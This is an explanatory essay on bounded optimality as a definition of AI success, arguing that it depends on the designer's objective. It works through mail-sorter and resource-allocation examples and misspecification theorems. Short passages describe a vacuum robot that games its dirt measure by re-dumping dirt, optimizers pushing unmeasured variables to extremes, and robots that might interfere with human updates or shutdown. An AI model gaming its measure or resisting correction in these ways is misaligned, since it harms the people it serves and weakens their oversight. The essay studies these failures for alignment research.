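# Bounded optimality as a definition of AI success and its dependence on the designer's objective

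## Defining success for a machine with limited computing power

Bounded optimality defines success for an artificial intelligence as running the best program that its hardware can run. The best program is the one that scores highest, on average, over the situations the machine is likely to face. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed this definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) to replace an older ideal, the perfectly rational agent that always takes the best available action. Their definition accounts for limits on speed and memory, but it takes the designer's scoring rule as given. Russell later argued that it is a mistake to build machines that optimize fixed objectives that people write down, an approach he calls AI's "standard model". His argument also applies to his own earlier definition.

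### An agent, its program and its score

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, uses a robot vacuum cleaner as its running example. The robot's world has two squares, A and B. The robot senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right or suck. The floor and its dirt are the robot's environment. A designer rarely knows exactly which floor the robot will encounter, so it helps to define an environment class, which is the set of situations the agent may face, with a probability for each.

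The agent program is the code that turns what the robot perceives into what it does. In the two-square world, this can be a one-line program that sucks up the dirt if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The architecture is the fixed hardware and interpreter that run the program, and its speed and memory are limited.

To compare programs, the designer needs a performance measure, a function external to the agent that scores the whole history of the world the agent brings about. Russell and Norvig try one that awards a point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. If clean squares stay clean, no other program has a higher expected score than the one-line program. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the same program does poorly, because the robot keeps moving between two clean squares until time runs out. A program that stops once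 both squares are clean scores higher. An environment together with a performance measure is called a task environment, and a program can be judged good or bad only relative to one.

The robot must usually act without knowing how things will turn out, and the standard way to choose an action is by its expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot has enough charge left to clean one room. The hall is dirty with probability 0.9, and cleaning it is worth 10 points. The kitchen is dirty with probability 0.4, and cleaning it is worth 30. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the hall and 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the kitchen, so the robot should go to the kitchen, even though the kitchen is probably clean already. If it does turn out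 to be clean, the choice was still right given the evidence. Russell and Norvig make the same point with the example of a man who acts rationally when he crosses an empty street to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him.

### Why "always take the best action" cannot be the goal

The obvious definition of a successful agent is one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given everything it has perceived so far. Russell and Subramanian call this perfect rationality, and economists and philosophers had long used the idea. It allows for missing information, as the cargo door example shows, but not for the work of calculating. The statistician Leonard Savage, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the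 person already knows, so the theory requires the person to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

When a machine acts in a changing world, the main drawback of longer computation is usually the delay. A short essay on bounded optimality in Edge, an online science magazine, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the person clear is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

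Russell and Subramanian illustrate the problem with chess. Their example is an ordinary personal computer that plays human grandmasters under tournament rules and is judged by the points it wins. A perfectly rational agent would maximize its expected points. Because chess is finite, a program could in principle find the best move by following every line of play to the end of the game, assuming that each side always picks its best reply, and working back to the present position. Such a program takes only a few lines to write. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Herbert Simon observed that it would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Tournament rules limit each player's time, so the program would lose on time while still searching for a move.

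Russell and Subramanian claim that no program that fits on the machine, however well written, can play as the perfectly rational agent would. The ideal way of playing exists mathematically, as a complete rule for what to do in every position with every amount of time left on the clock, but no program can produce those moves on that computer before they are due. They therefore distinguish computability from feasibility. A behaviour is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible if a program on this machine gives it at the right moment. Far fewer behaviours are feasible than computable.

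AI researchers had mostly settled for a weaker standard, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. Such a system eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to think. An exhaustive chess program has this property, though it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Researchers valued the property as a sign of capability in principle and hoped that speedups and approximations would lead to useful behaviour. Russell and Subramanian doubted that such designs were good starting points, though they admitted they had no proof. They wrote that people who built working systems, meanwhile, often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error.

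A more natural repair is to have the machine reason about which computations are worth doing. A chess player does this when she ignores a line that depends on her opponent making a stupid reply. In the ideal version, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, the system carries out the best possible combination of computations and final action for each decision. In chess, that means examining exactly the positions that lead to the best move available within the time limit. Rough versions work well in practice, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead. The ideal version has the same problem it was meant to solve, because working out which computations are best is itself a computation that takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

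### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian change what the designer optimizes, from individual actions or computations to the program that generates both. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs a program with the highest expected score over the environment class, among all the programs its architecture can run. This definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that computes for too long acts too late and scores lower. The same applies to time spent choosing which computations to run.

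A machine with finite memory must have a best program, because it can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them scores at least as well as all the rest. Russell (2017) wanted this guarantee, recalling in the interview *Defining Intelligence* that he sought a definition that "would necessarily have a solution". He argued that AI will never get anywhere if it is the field that builds perfect utility maximizers, since nobody can build one even for chess. From reading philosophy, he had learned to treat a paradox as a sign that people have set themselves the wrong problem. In his view, the question of what a machine ought to do when it cannot calculate what it ought to do has no answer, but one can still ask how to configure the machine so that it does best on average.

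The set of possible programs is finite but very large. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the computer has eight megabytes of program memory. That is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, or about 67 million, so the machine can hold 2<sup>(2<sup>26</sup>)</sup> different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those will have the best expected results under tournament conditions. A best program is therefore guaranteed to exist, but Russell and Subramanian had not identified it. They agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had examined how a philosophy department admits its PhD students, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

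Several researchers contributed to the idea of bounded optimality. Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s while arguing against economic theory's "economic man", who calculates everything. He studied agents that satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option above a preset level. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and he later distinguished type I rationality, which ignores this, from type II, which accounts for it. The phrase "bounded optimality" was in use by 1987, when Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied it to maximising the value of computation, given assumptions about a system's resources and the problems it will meet. In *Bounded optimality*, on his website, Horvitz traces the notion to that paper and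 distinguishes it from Simon's heuristic approach. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Do the right thing*, then argued that rationality should be a property of programs on a finite architecture and of their behaviour over time, rather than of single decisions. Russell and Subramanian credit many of their early ideas to discussions with Eric Wefald, who died in 1989.

Horvitz had also cautioned that bounded optimality might not be well defined in every setting, partly because the right decision about how to reason could depend on reasoning at a still higher level. He noted that a system trying to find and confirm its own optimum in real time could use more computing time than the answer was worth. Russell and Subramanian's version addresses much of this by having the designer search for the best program before the machine runs. The designer may fail to find it, but the search uses none of the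 machine's computing time.

Game theorists had found that choosing programs instead of actions can change the answer to a problem as well as make it tractable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds and can reason without limit, betrayal throughout is the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman's about players that are simple machines with limited memory. An essentially cooperative equilibrium exists for these players if the number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a bounded optimality result in which memory is limited instead of speed.

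### Three claims, and the one that looked safe

In support of their definition, Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded-optimal systems are desirable in practice and that researchers can construct programs and prove them bounded-optimal. They also claimed that AI as a whole can usefully be characterized as the study of bounded optimality, particularly where task environments are complex and computers are reasonably powerful.

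Most of their paper is about the second claim, which they support with theorems about a simple class of machines and illustrate with an automated mail sorter. They acknowledged that the third might not last. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar proposal, which is to judge a software agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them. But it builds on Simon's looser notion and requires reasonable decisions, whereas Russell and Subramanian required the best program.

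They defended the first claim in one sentence, saying it was unlikely to be controversial, and it is easy to see why. They held that a theoretical property is worth studying only if designers can build systems that have it and people care whether real systems have it. Perfect rationality fails the first condition because nobody can build it, and calculative rationality fails the second because a chess program that takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long is no use to anyone. Bounded optimality describes what a machine actually does in the time available, with the hardware it has. Anyone who accepts the performance measure and the probabilities in the environment class has no reason to prefer another program to the bounded optimal one for that machine. That program may still perform badly if the machine is feeble or the task is very hard, but no alternative is expected to do better.

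That argument is sound, but it applies only to someone who accepts the performance measure. This condition is easy to meet in chess, where the tournament rules define the value of a win. It is harder to meet in household cleaning. Russell and Norvig consider judging a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A robot can maximize that measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Among all the programs its hardware can run, the bounded-optimal one might be the one that repeats this cycle fastest. The robot would then succeed by the measure its company chose, but its owner would want to get rid of it.

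When a machine affects several people, a bounded-optimal program can be undesirable to some of them even if the designer specified the objective without mistakes. For an automated taxi, Russell and Norvig list a correct destination, low fuel use, a short and cheap trip, few traffic violations, little disturbance to other drivers, safety, comfort and profit, noting that some of these goals conflict. The firm that owns the taxi may care most about profit, a late passenger may care most about speed, and a cyclist in the next lane may care about neither. Each way of weighting the goals has its own bounded-optimal program for the same onboard computer, and those programs may drive the taxi quite differently. Calling one of them desirable therefore requires specifying for whom and by what measure.

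## Where the designer's objective enters the definition

The designer's objective enters Russell and Subramanian's formal definition as the performance measure, which they call the utility function and write as U. U assigns a number to each complete history, such as where the robot and the dirt were at every moment of an eight-hour shift. This number does not depend on how the program reached its decisions, or on whether it reasoned at all.

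A program produces a history by running on a machine in some environment. The architecture M runs the program l one time step at a time. Each step produces an action, which may be no action if the program is still computing. The environment changes in response, the sensors pick up the change, and the next step begins. In the basic version nothing in this loop is random, so l, M and the environment E together fix a single history, and the program's value is the score of that history:

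V(l, M, E) = U(the history that l produces when M runs it in E)

Limits on speed enter at this point, because the same program on a slower machine produces a different history.

Over an environment class **E**, in which each environment has a probability p(E), the program's value is the weighted average:

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

The bounded-optimal program, l<sub>opt</sub>, is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run.

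The perfectly rational agent maximizes the same V, with the same U and probabilities, but over every conceivable way of acting, feasible or not. Bounded optimality therefore narrows the set of candidates without changing how they are scored.

Of the three inputs, M is a fact about the hardware, and the designer supplies the probabilities and U. The probabilities are easier to check than U. A designer who assumes that letters reach a sorting machine every ten seconds can compare that assumption with a log of arrivals. But U depends on how bad it is to send a letter to the wrong town, and someone has to decide that because it can't be read from a log.

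Russell and Subramanian describe U as "external to the agent". It defines the designer's problem, and the program that solves it need not contain any representation of U. The one-line vacuum program, for example, scores well or badly on a measure that appears nowhere in its code. Some agents do compute a reward of their own, which may or may not match U. A mistake in U affects the designer's choice of program, but the finished program may contain nothing that could reveal the mistake.

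Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, drew a related conclusion from Russell and Wefald's earlier version of the idea. Tash argued that when a machine is too limited to work out its best action, rationality belongs to the designer's choice of that machine over the others that could have been built, rather than to the machine alone. Only someone outside the machine can judge that choice, and only yet another outsider, who brings further assumptions, can judge whether the designer's probabilities were sensible. Tash made this point about probabilities, but it applies at least as strongly to U, because nothing else in the definition could show that U is wrong.

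### Deadlines are part of the objective

Russell and Subramanian put deadlines mainly in the utility function U, rather than in the description of the environment. They compare a deadline to a starter's pistol, which also comes at a certain moment. An action gains nothing before the pistol or after the deadline, and that difference is a matter of scoring. Formally, a task has a fixed deadline if an action earns the same at any time before the deadline and makes no difference to the score afterwards. A task has a fixed time cost if each second of delay takes a set amount off the score, as when a taxi is waiting with its meter running.

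To prove results, they use a very simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision procedures, or rules. Each rule takes a known time and then recommends an action. Its quality is the expected score from following that recommendation. When time runs out, the machine acts on the recommendation of the best rule that has finished. Their small example has three rules, with these qualities and running times:

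- Rule 1: quality 0.2, 2 seconds
- Rule 2: quality 0.5, 5 seconds
- Rule 3: quality 0.7, 7 seconds

If the deadline is known, they prove that a single rule is enough: the best one that finishes in time. With six seconds available that is rule 2, and with eight seconds it is rule 3. If each second of running time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after that deduction. At a deduction of 0.05 per second, rule 3 scores 0.35, rule 2 scores 0.25 and rule 1 scores 0.10. All three rules gain 0.1 of quality per second, so if the designer sets the deduction above 0.1, every rule scores below zero and the machine does better to run none. The hardware and the rules are the same in all these cases, and only the value the designer puts on time differs.

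### The mail sorter

The paper's main illustration is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and drops it into a bin. The machine has to act before the next letter arrives, and the arrival time is random. Russell and Subramanian based the example on an existing sorter that used a single neural network on a chip. They asked whether a sequence of networks, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, would do better.

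A letter can go to the correct bin, a wrong bin or a reject bin, or the next letter can arrive too soon and jam the machine. Jams cannot occur in this design, because a signal announces the next letter and the machine acts at once. A correct bin scores 1 and a wrong bin scores 0, with no loss of generality, because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The designer must then choose the value of a rejected letter, u<sub>3</sub>. If u<sub>3</sub> is 0, rejecting a letter is as bad as sending it to a wrong bin. If it is 0.9, rejecting a letter is almost as good as sorting it correctly. The only assumption about u<sub>3</sub> is that a rejection is no worse than a wrong bin. The choice affects the program, because the method automatically drops any network whose accuracy is below u<sub>3</sub>. The designer also sets the weights that combine accuracy,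 rejection rate and speed into the overall score.

For the simulation they created 40 hypothetical networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose with running time, from about 59% at one second to 93% at three. They compared the optimized sequence with three simpler programs: the best single network, the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, and the network that would finish in 90% of cases. Both the sequence and the best single network did best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher than the single network with no extra computing resources. When letters came more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because running a quick network first gives the machine an answer even if the next letter comes early. In a second test the gaps still averaged 20 seconds, but their spread varied. The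 sequence's score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network widened as arrivals became less predictable.

The 7% is a gain in U. One benefit of the sequence is fewer rejections, whose value depends on u<sub>3</sub> and the weights. A postal service that considers misdirected letters worse than rejected ones would get a different figure, and possibly a different program.

### One machine, two objectives

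To calculate the effect, suppose the three rules are networks that read postcodes, and a rule's quality is its chance of picking the correct bin. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. If no network has finished when it arrives, the machine rejects the current letter. The stated objective gives 1 for a correct bin and 0 for anything else, so a wrong bin scores the same as a rejection.

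One program runs rule 1 and then rule 2, finishing rule 1 after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7. With probability 0.5 the next letter arrives between those times, and the machine follows rule 1. With probability 0.3 it arrives later, and the machine follows rule 2. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 2 alone finishes before the next letter arrives in half of all cases, so it also scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No other sequence of these rules scores above 0.25, and Russell and Subramanian name rule 1 followed by rule 2 as a bounded-optimal program for this deadline.

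Now suppose that a misdirected letter really does harm, and that the intended objective scores it at −1. The programs behave exactly as before, but their scores change:

| Program | Correct bin | Wrong bin | Rejected | Score if a wrong bin is 0 | Score if a wrong bin is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Rule 2 alone | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
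| Rule 3 alone | 21% | 9% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The ranking reverses under the intended objective. The program that was tied for best now scores below 0, which is what a machine that rejects every letter would score. Out of 10,000 letters, the program misdirects 5,500, while rule 3 alone misdirects 900, and it delivers only 400 more letters correctly than rule 3 alone. The designer could know every probability in the table exactly, prove that the program is bounded-optimal, and still install it.

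A mistake of less than a full point can also change which program is best. Any penalty for a wrong bin breaks the tie in favour of rule 2 alone. Once the penalty exceeds a quarter of the value of a correct delivery, rule 3 is the best program. Above about 2.3 times that value, the machine should reject everything. On the paper's scale, where a wrong bin always scores 0, raising the penalty from nothing to a full point is the same as raising u<sub>3</sub> from 0 to 0.5.

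Russell and Subramanian found a way to protect a program against uncertainty about how U depends on time. Their "universal" program runs a series of programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last. With the three rules, the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds run no rule, rule 1, rule 1 again and rule 3, respectively. On a machine four times as fast, this series does at least as well as the program designed for the actual deadline, whatever it is. But the guarantee covers only objectives that rank the available actions in the same order and differ in how they treat time. It doesn't cover changing the score of a wrong bin from 0 to −1, because following rule 1's advice then becomes worse than rejecting the letter.

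### The error term missing from the learning theorem

In practice a designer does not start with rules of known quality, so Russell and Subramanian asked how good a program can be if a learning algorithm has to find the rules from experience. The algorithm observes training episodes and the score each one earned, and learns one rule for each possible running time. A learned rule may be worse than the best possible rule with that running time by at most ε, and the estimate of its quality may be off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>. The designer then builds the sequence of rules that is best according to these estimates.

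They prove (Theorem 7) that, with high probability, the resulting program's value is at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> below that of the bounded-optimal program. The proof starts with the sequence that would be optimal if all the rules were perfect. Replacing each rule with its learned version lowers the program's value by at most ε, because that value is a weighted average of the qualities of the rules. The designer may pick a different sequence, but only if its estimated value is at least as high. That estimate may be too high by up to ε<sub>q</sub>, and the estimate for the original sequence may be too low by up to ε<sub>q</sub>, so the choice can lose up to another 2ε<sub>q</sub>.

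Both terms shrink as the algorithm sees more episodes. The paper adds that similar bounds could cover the case where the algorithm must also estimate the running times, the time cost or the deadlines. It does not include a term for errors in the values assigned to outcomes. U has already scored the training episodes, so if U gives a wrong bin a score of 0, the algorithm learns more and more precisely how to act in a world where wrong bins do not matter.

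The missing term is easy to derive. Write V<sub>s</sub> for a program's expected score by the stated objective and V<sub>i</sub> for its expected score by the intended one. Let l<sub>s</sub> and l<sub>i</sub> be the best programs by each measure, and suppose that the two objectives differ by at most δ on every history. Expected scores are averages over histories, so V<sub>s</sub> and V<sub>i</sub> also differ by at most δ for every program. It follows that

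V<sub>i</sub>(l<sub>s</sub>) ≥ V<sub>s</sub>(l<sub>s</sub>) − δ ≥ V<sub>s</sub>(l<sub>i</sub>) − δ ≥ V<sub>i</sub>(l<sub>i</sub>) − 2δ

The middle step holds because l<sub>s</sub> is the best program by the stated objective. A designer who optimizes the stated objective therefore loses at most 2δ, as measured by the intended objective. For a learned program the full bound becomes ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> + 2δ, and training cannot reduce the 2δ term.

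The factor of two is needed. Suppose two programs tie on the stated objective, but the intended objective scores one of them δ higher and the other δ lower. A designer who picks the worse one loses exactly 2δ. In the mail example, δ is 1 per letter, so the bound allows a loss of 2, and the actual loss is 0.12 − (−0.30) = 0.42. Because the stated score is never too low in that example, we can tighten the bound by subtracting half a point from every stated score, which halves δ without changing the ranking of programs. Scores add up from letter to letter, so over 10,000 letters the loss is 4,200 points. The bound is the same for any machine, but the actual loss can grow with the program's power to optimize.

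A small δ guarantees a small loss but is not necessary for one. If the designer's numbers are all double the intended ones, δ may be very large even though the same program is optimal under both objectives. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) offers a better measure, a distance called STARC. A small STARC distance between two objectives is sufficient and necessary for the worst-case loss to be low. For two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, a small value is neither sufficient nor necessary. But calculating any of these distances requires writing down both objectives, and a designer who could write down the intended objective would use it.

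### Why the gap is rarely small or known

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, though its terms look complete. A complete contract would specify what should happen in every possible state of the world. People almost never write one, because they cannot think of every contingency, it costs too much to draft terms for the ones they do think of, and some of what matters is impossible to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each reason and conclude that misspecified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Bounded optimality allows for the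 machine's limited reasoning, but the first reason on their list is the limited reasoning of the designer. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct score for every possible output to every possible input.

The 2δ bound needs δ to hold on every history, including those the designer never imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-authored, illustrates the difficulty with an engineer named Alice. She wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and she expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths. Her scoring rule works well on both. Then the robot meets lava, which her rule does not cover and scores arbitrarily. An objective that penalized lava would have led to the same behaviour in every setting Alice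 had considered, so she could not have told the two apart by testing. Good test results are evidence that δ is small on the histories that came up, but δ remains unknown on the others.

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how large the gap can be, even in familiar situations. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a reward function that gives points at each step, and the total serves as U. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and found nine reward functions that they could analyse in detail. They compared two histories, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the history with the crash a higher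 total.

The remaining two gave the crash a lower score than staying parked, but that alone does not make a reward function safe. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving still scores higher than staying parked. Staying parked scores higher only if the car crashes on more than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine reward functions and compared it with estimates of how often people crash. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

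One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. Mild penalties also have a practical purpose, because a learner that loses too much by crashing may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that risk but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A designer who never raises the penalty has specified an objective that almost nobody intends.

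Since designers cannot compare their objective directly with the intended one, Muslimani and colleagues proposed comparing it with people's judgements. A person picks the better history in each of several pairs, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the reward function agrees with those choices, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. The coefficient is useful for catching errors, but a perfect score does not bound δ, because it covers only the pairs that someone compared and reflects the order of the scores, not their size. In the mail example, a designer who sets the penalty for a wrong bin at 0.1 when it should be 1 ranks the three outcomes correctly but still chooses rule 2 over rule 3. Asking people to compare gambles between outcomes, which the coefficient also allows, could expose that mistake.

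Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested how well practitioners can set an objective by hand. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. They could watch pairs of video clips and see which one an expert preferred. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. They changed their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which fits one participant whose weights worked nearly every time and four whose weights almost never did. The other six also saw the alignment coefficient after each change. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time.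 The groups were small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The task was also easier than most real ones, because the researchers supplied features they assumed were sufficient to express the goal, and participants only had to find the weights.

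## How a better optimizer can do worse by the intended objective

A faster machine can run every program that a slower one can, and it finishes more of them in time. Its bounded-optimal program therefore scores at least as high on the stated objective. Bounded optimality does not guarantee this for the intended objective, so a hardware upgrade can lower the score on that objective.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes a 2014 comment in which Russell gave a reason to expect this. Suppose a system optimizes a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. This usually happens because the variables share a resource. Time, money or space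 that goes into an unmeasured variable could go into a measured one, so the optimizer gains by moving all of it. A variable unconnected to anything in the objective may stay where it is.

A ceiling on the score does not remove this pressure. Soares takes an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Once the cauldron is full, more water adds nothing to the score. But the broom maximizes its expected score, so if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still gain by using spare resources to reduce the remaining 0.1% of doubt. A more capable broom would therefore keep fetching water after one with no spare resources had stopped.

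### Ten units and two goods

Suppose people have ten units of some resource, such as staff hours, to divide between two goods. The stated objective counts only the first good, which gets x units. People value both goods, with diminishing returns, so the intended objective is

√x + √(10 − x)

At the start, x is 2. The machines in the table differ only in how far they can raise x before time runs out.

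| Units the machine can move | First good (x) | Second good | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Every machine in the table does as well by the stated objective as its hardware allows, and the stated score rises with each row. True value peaks at the even split, and a machine that can move more than six units leaves people worse off than they would be with no machine. If the world had started at x = 5, even the weakest machine would have done harm.

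Optimizing an incomplete objective can still increase true value. Suppose the first good matters three times as much, so that true value is 3√x + √(10 − x). The starting point is worth 7.07, the machine that moves three units reaches 8.94, and the one that takes everything reaches 9.49. The best possible value is 10, at x = 9, so the strongest machine overshoots slightly but still does better than the weaker one. Whether extra power helps depends on how much people value what the objective omits and how much of it they have left.

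### When an incomplete objective must end in loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out the general conditions. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility increases with each one. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits which combinations are possible, so increasing some attributes eventually requires reducing others. The person's stated objective, called the proxy, can include only J of the L attributes. A robot then moves the world through possible states, raising the proxy either to its maximum or without limit.

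Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the four squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the proxy raises its two attributes to about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair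 of attributes.

They first prove that if the robot's path settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. That floor may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which the result is disastrous. Given a utility level u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. At least one unmentioned attribute must also have a sufficiently low floor. Under these conditions, fully optimizing any proxy that rises with its J attributes brings utility down to u or below.

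The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u, which exists because the set of such states is compact. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy score by taking a little from an attribute the proxy doesn't mention and adding a little to one it does. A robot that optimizes completely must therefore exceed that state's proxy score, and every state with a higher proxy score is worth less than u. The argument does not depend on the robot's algorithm. The compactness condition is necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a path on which the robot keeps returning to states worth at least u.

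Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero. This result assumes that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum.

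The floor determines how bad the loss can get. In the ten-unit example with square roots, people can do without the second good, so true value never drops below 3.16. With logarithms, true value is ln x + ln(10 − x). It still rises at first, from 2.77 at x = 2 to 3.22 at x = 5. But it is −2.30 when only a hundredth of a unit remains for the second good, and it falls without limit as that amount approaches zero. This is closer to the story of King Midas that opens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, since Midas had plenty of gold but could not do without food.

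The example also depends on the fixed constraint, perhaps the easiest assumption to dispute, since people want powerful machines partly because they may create more resources. Suppose the strongest machine also increases the ten units to forty and spends them all on the first good. With square roots, true value becomes √40, or 6.32, more than any division of the original ten could give, so growth can compensate people for losing a luxury. With logarithms, the result is still unboundedly bad, because no amount of growth replaces a necessity that the objective leaves out.

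### Remedies that limit the robot or update its objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes fixed at their present levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But it is hard to get a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. The remedy also gives up some benefits. In the ten-unit example it achieves nothing, because the robot can increase the first good only by taking from the second.

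The other change lets the person stop the robot or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. In that case, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. If the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any small enough step that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The person then reassesses the attributes and updates the list.

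In the ten-unit example, at x = 2, true value gains about 0.35 per unit added to the first good and loses about 0.18 per unit taken from the second, so the person should name the first good. At x = 5 the two rates are equal, and the person should stop the robot. With more attributes, this method can stall before reaching the best state, because it guarantees improvement only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Combining the two changes avoids this. If the person keeps naming the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best possible state.

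These proofs require the person to see the whole state of the world, know which attributes matter most at the moment, and react before the robot leaves the region where the guarantee holds. A faster robot leaves that region sooner, so extra computing power makes the remedy harder to apply unless people can also check more often. The proofs also require that the robot not interfere with the updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave for later work the case where the robot is uncertain about the person's preferences.

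### Naming everything is not enough

The theorem covers objectives that omit something, but an objective that includes everything that matters can also be faulty. Neth made a related criticism in 2026, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), that an objective could mention every attribute and still be simpler than the real one. Cross and colleagues study objectives that rise with every attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The mail sorter's objective had this kind of fault, because it included wrong bins but gave them the wrong score.

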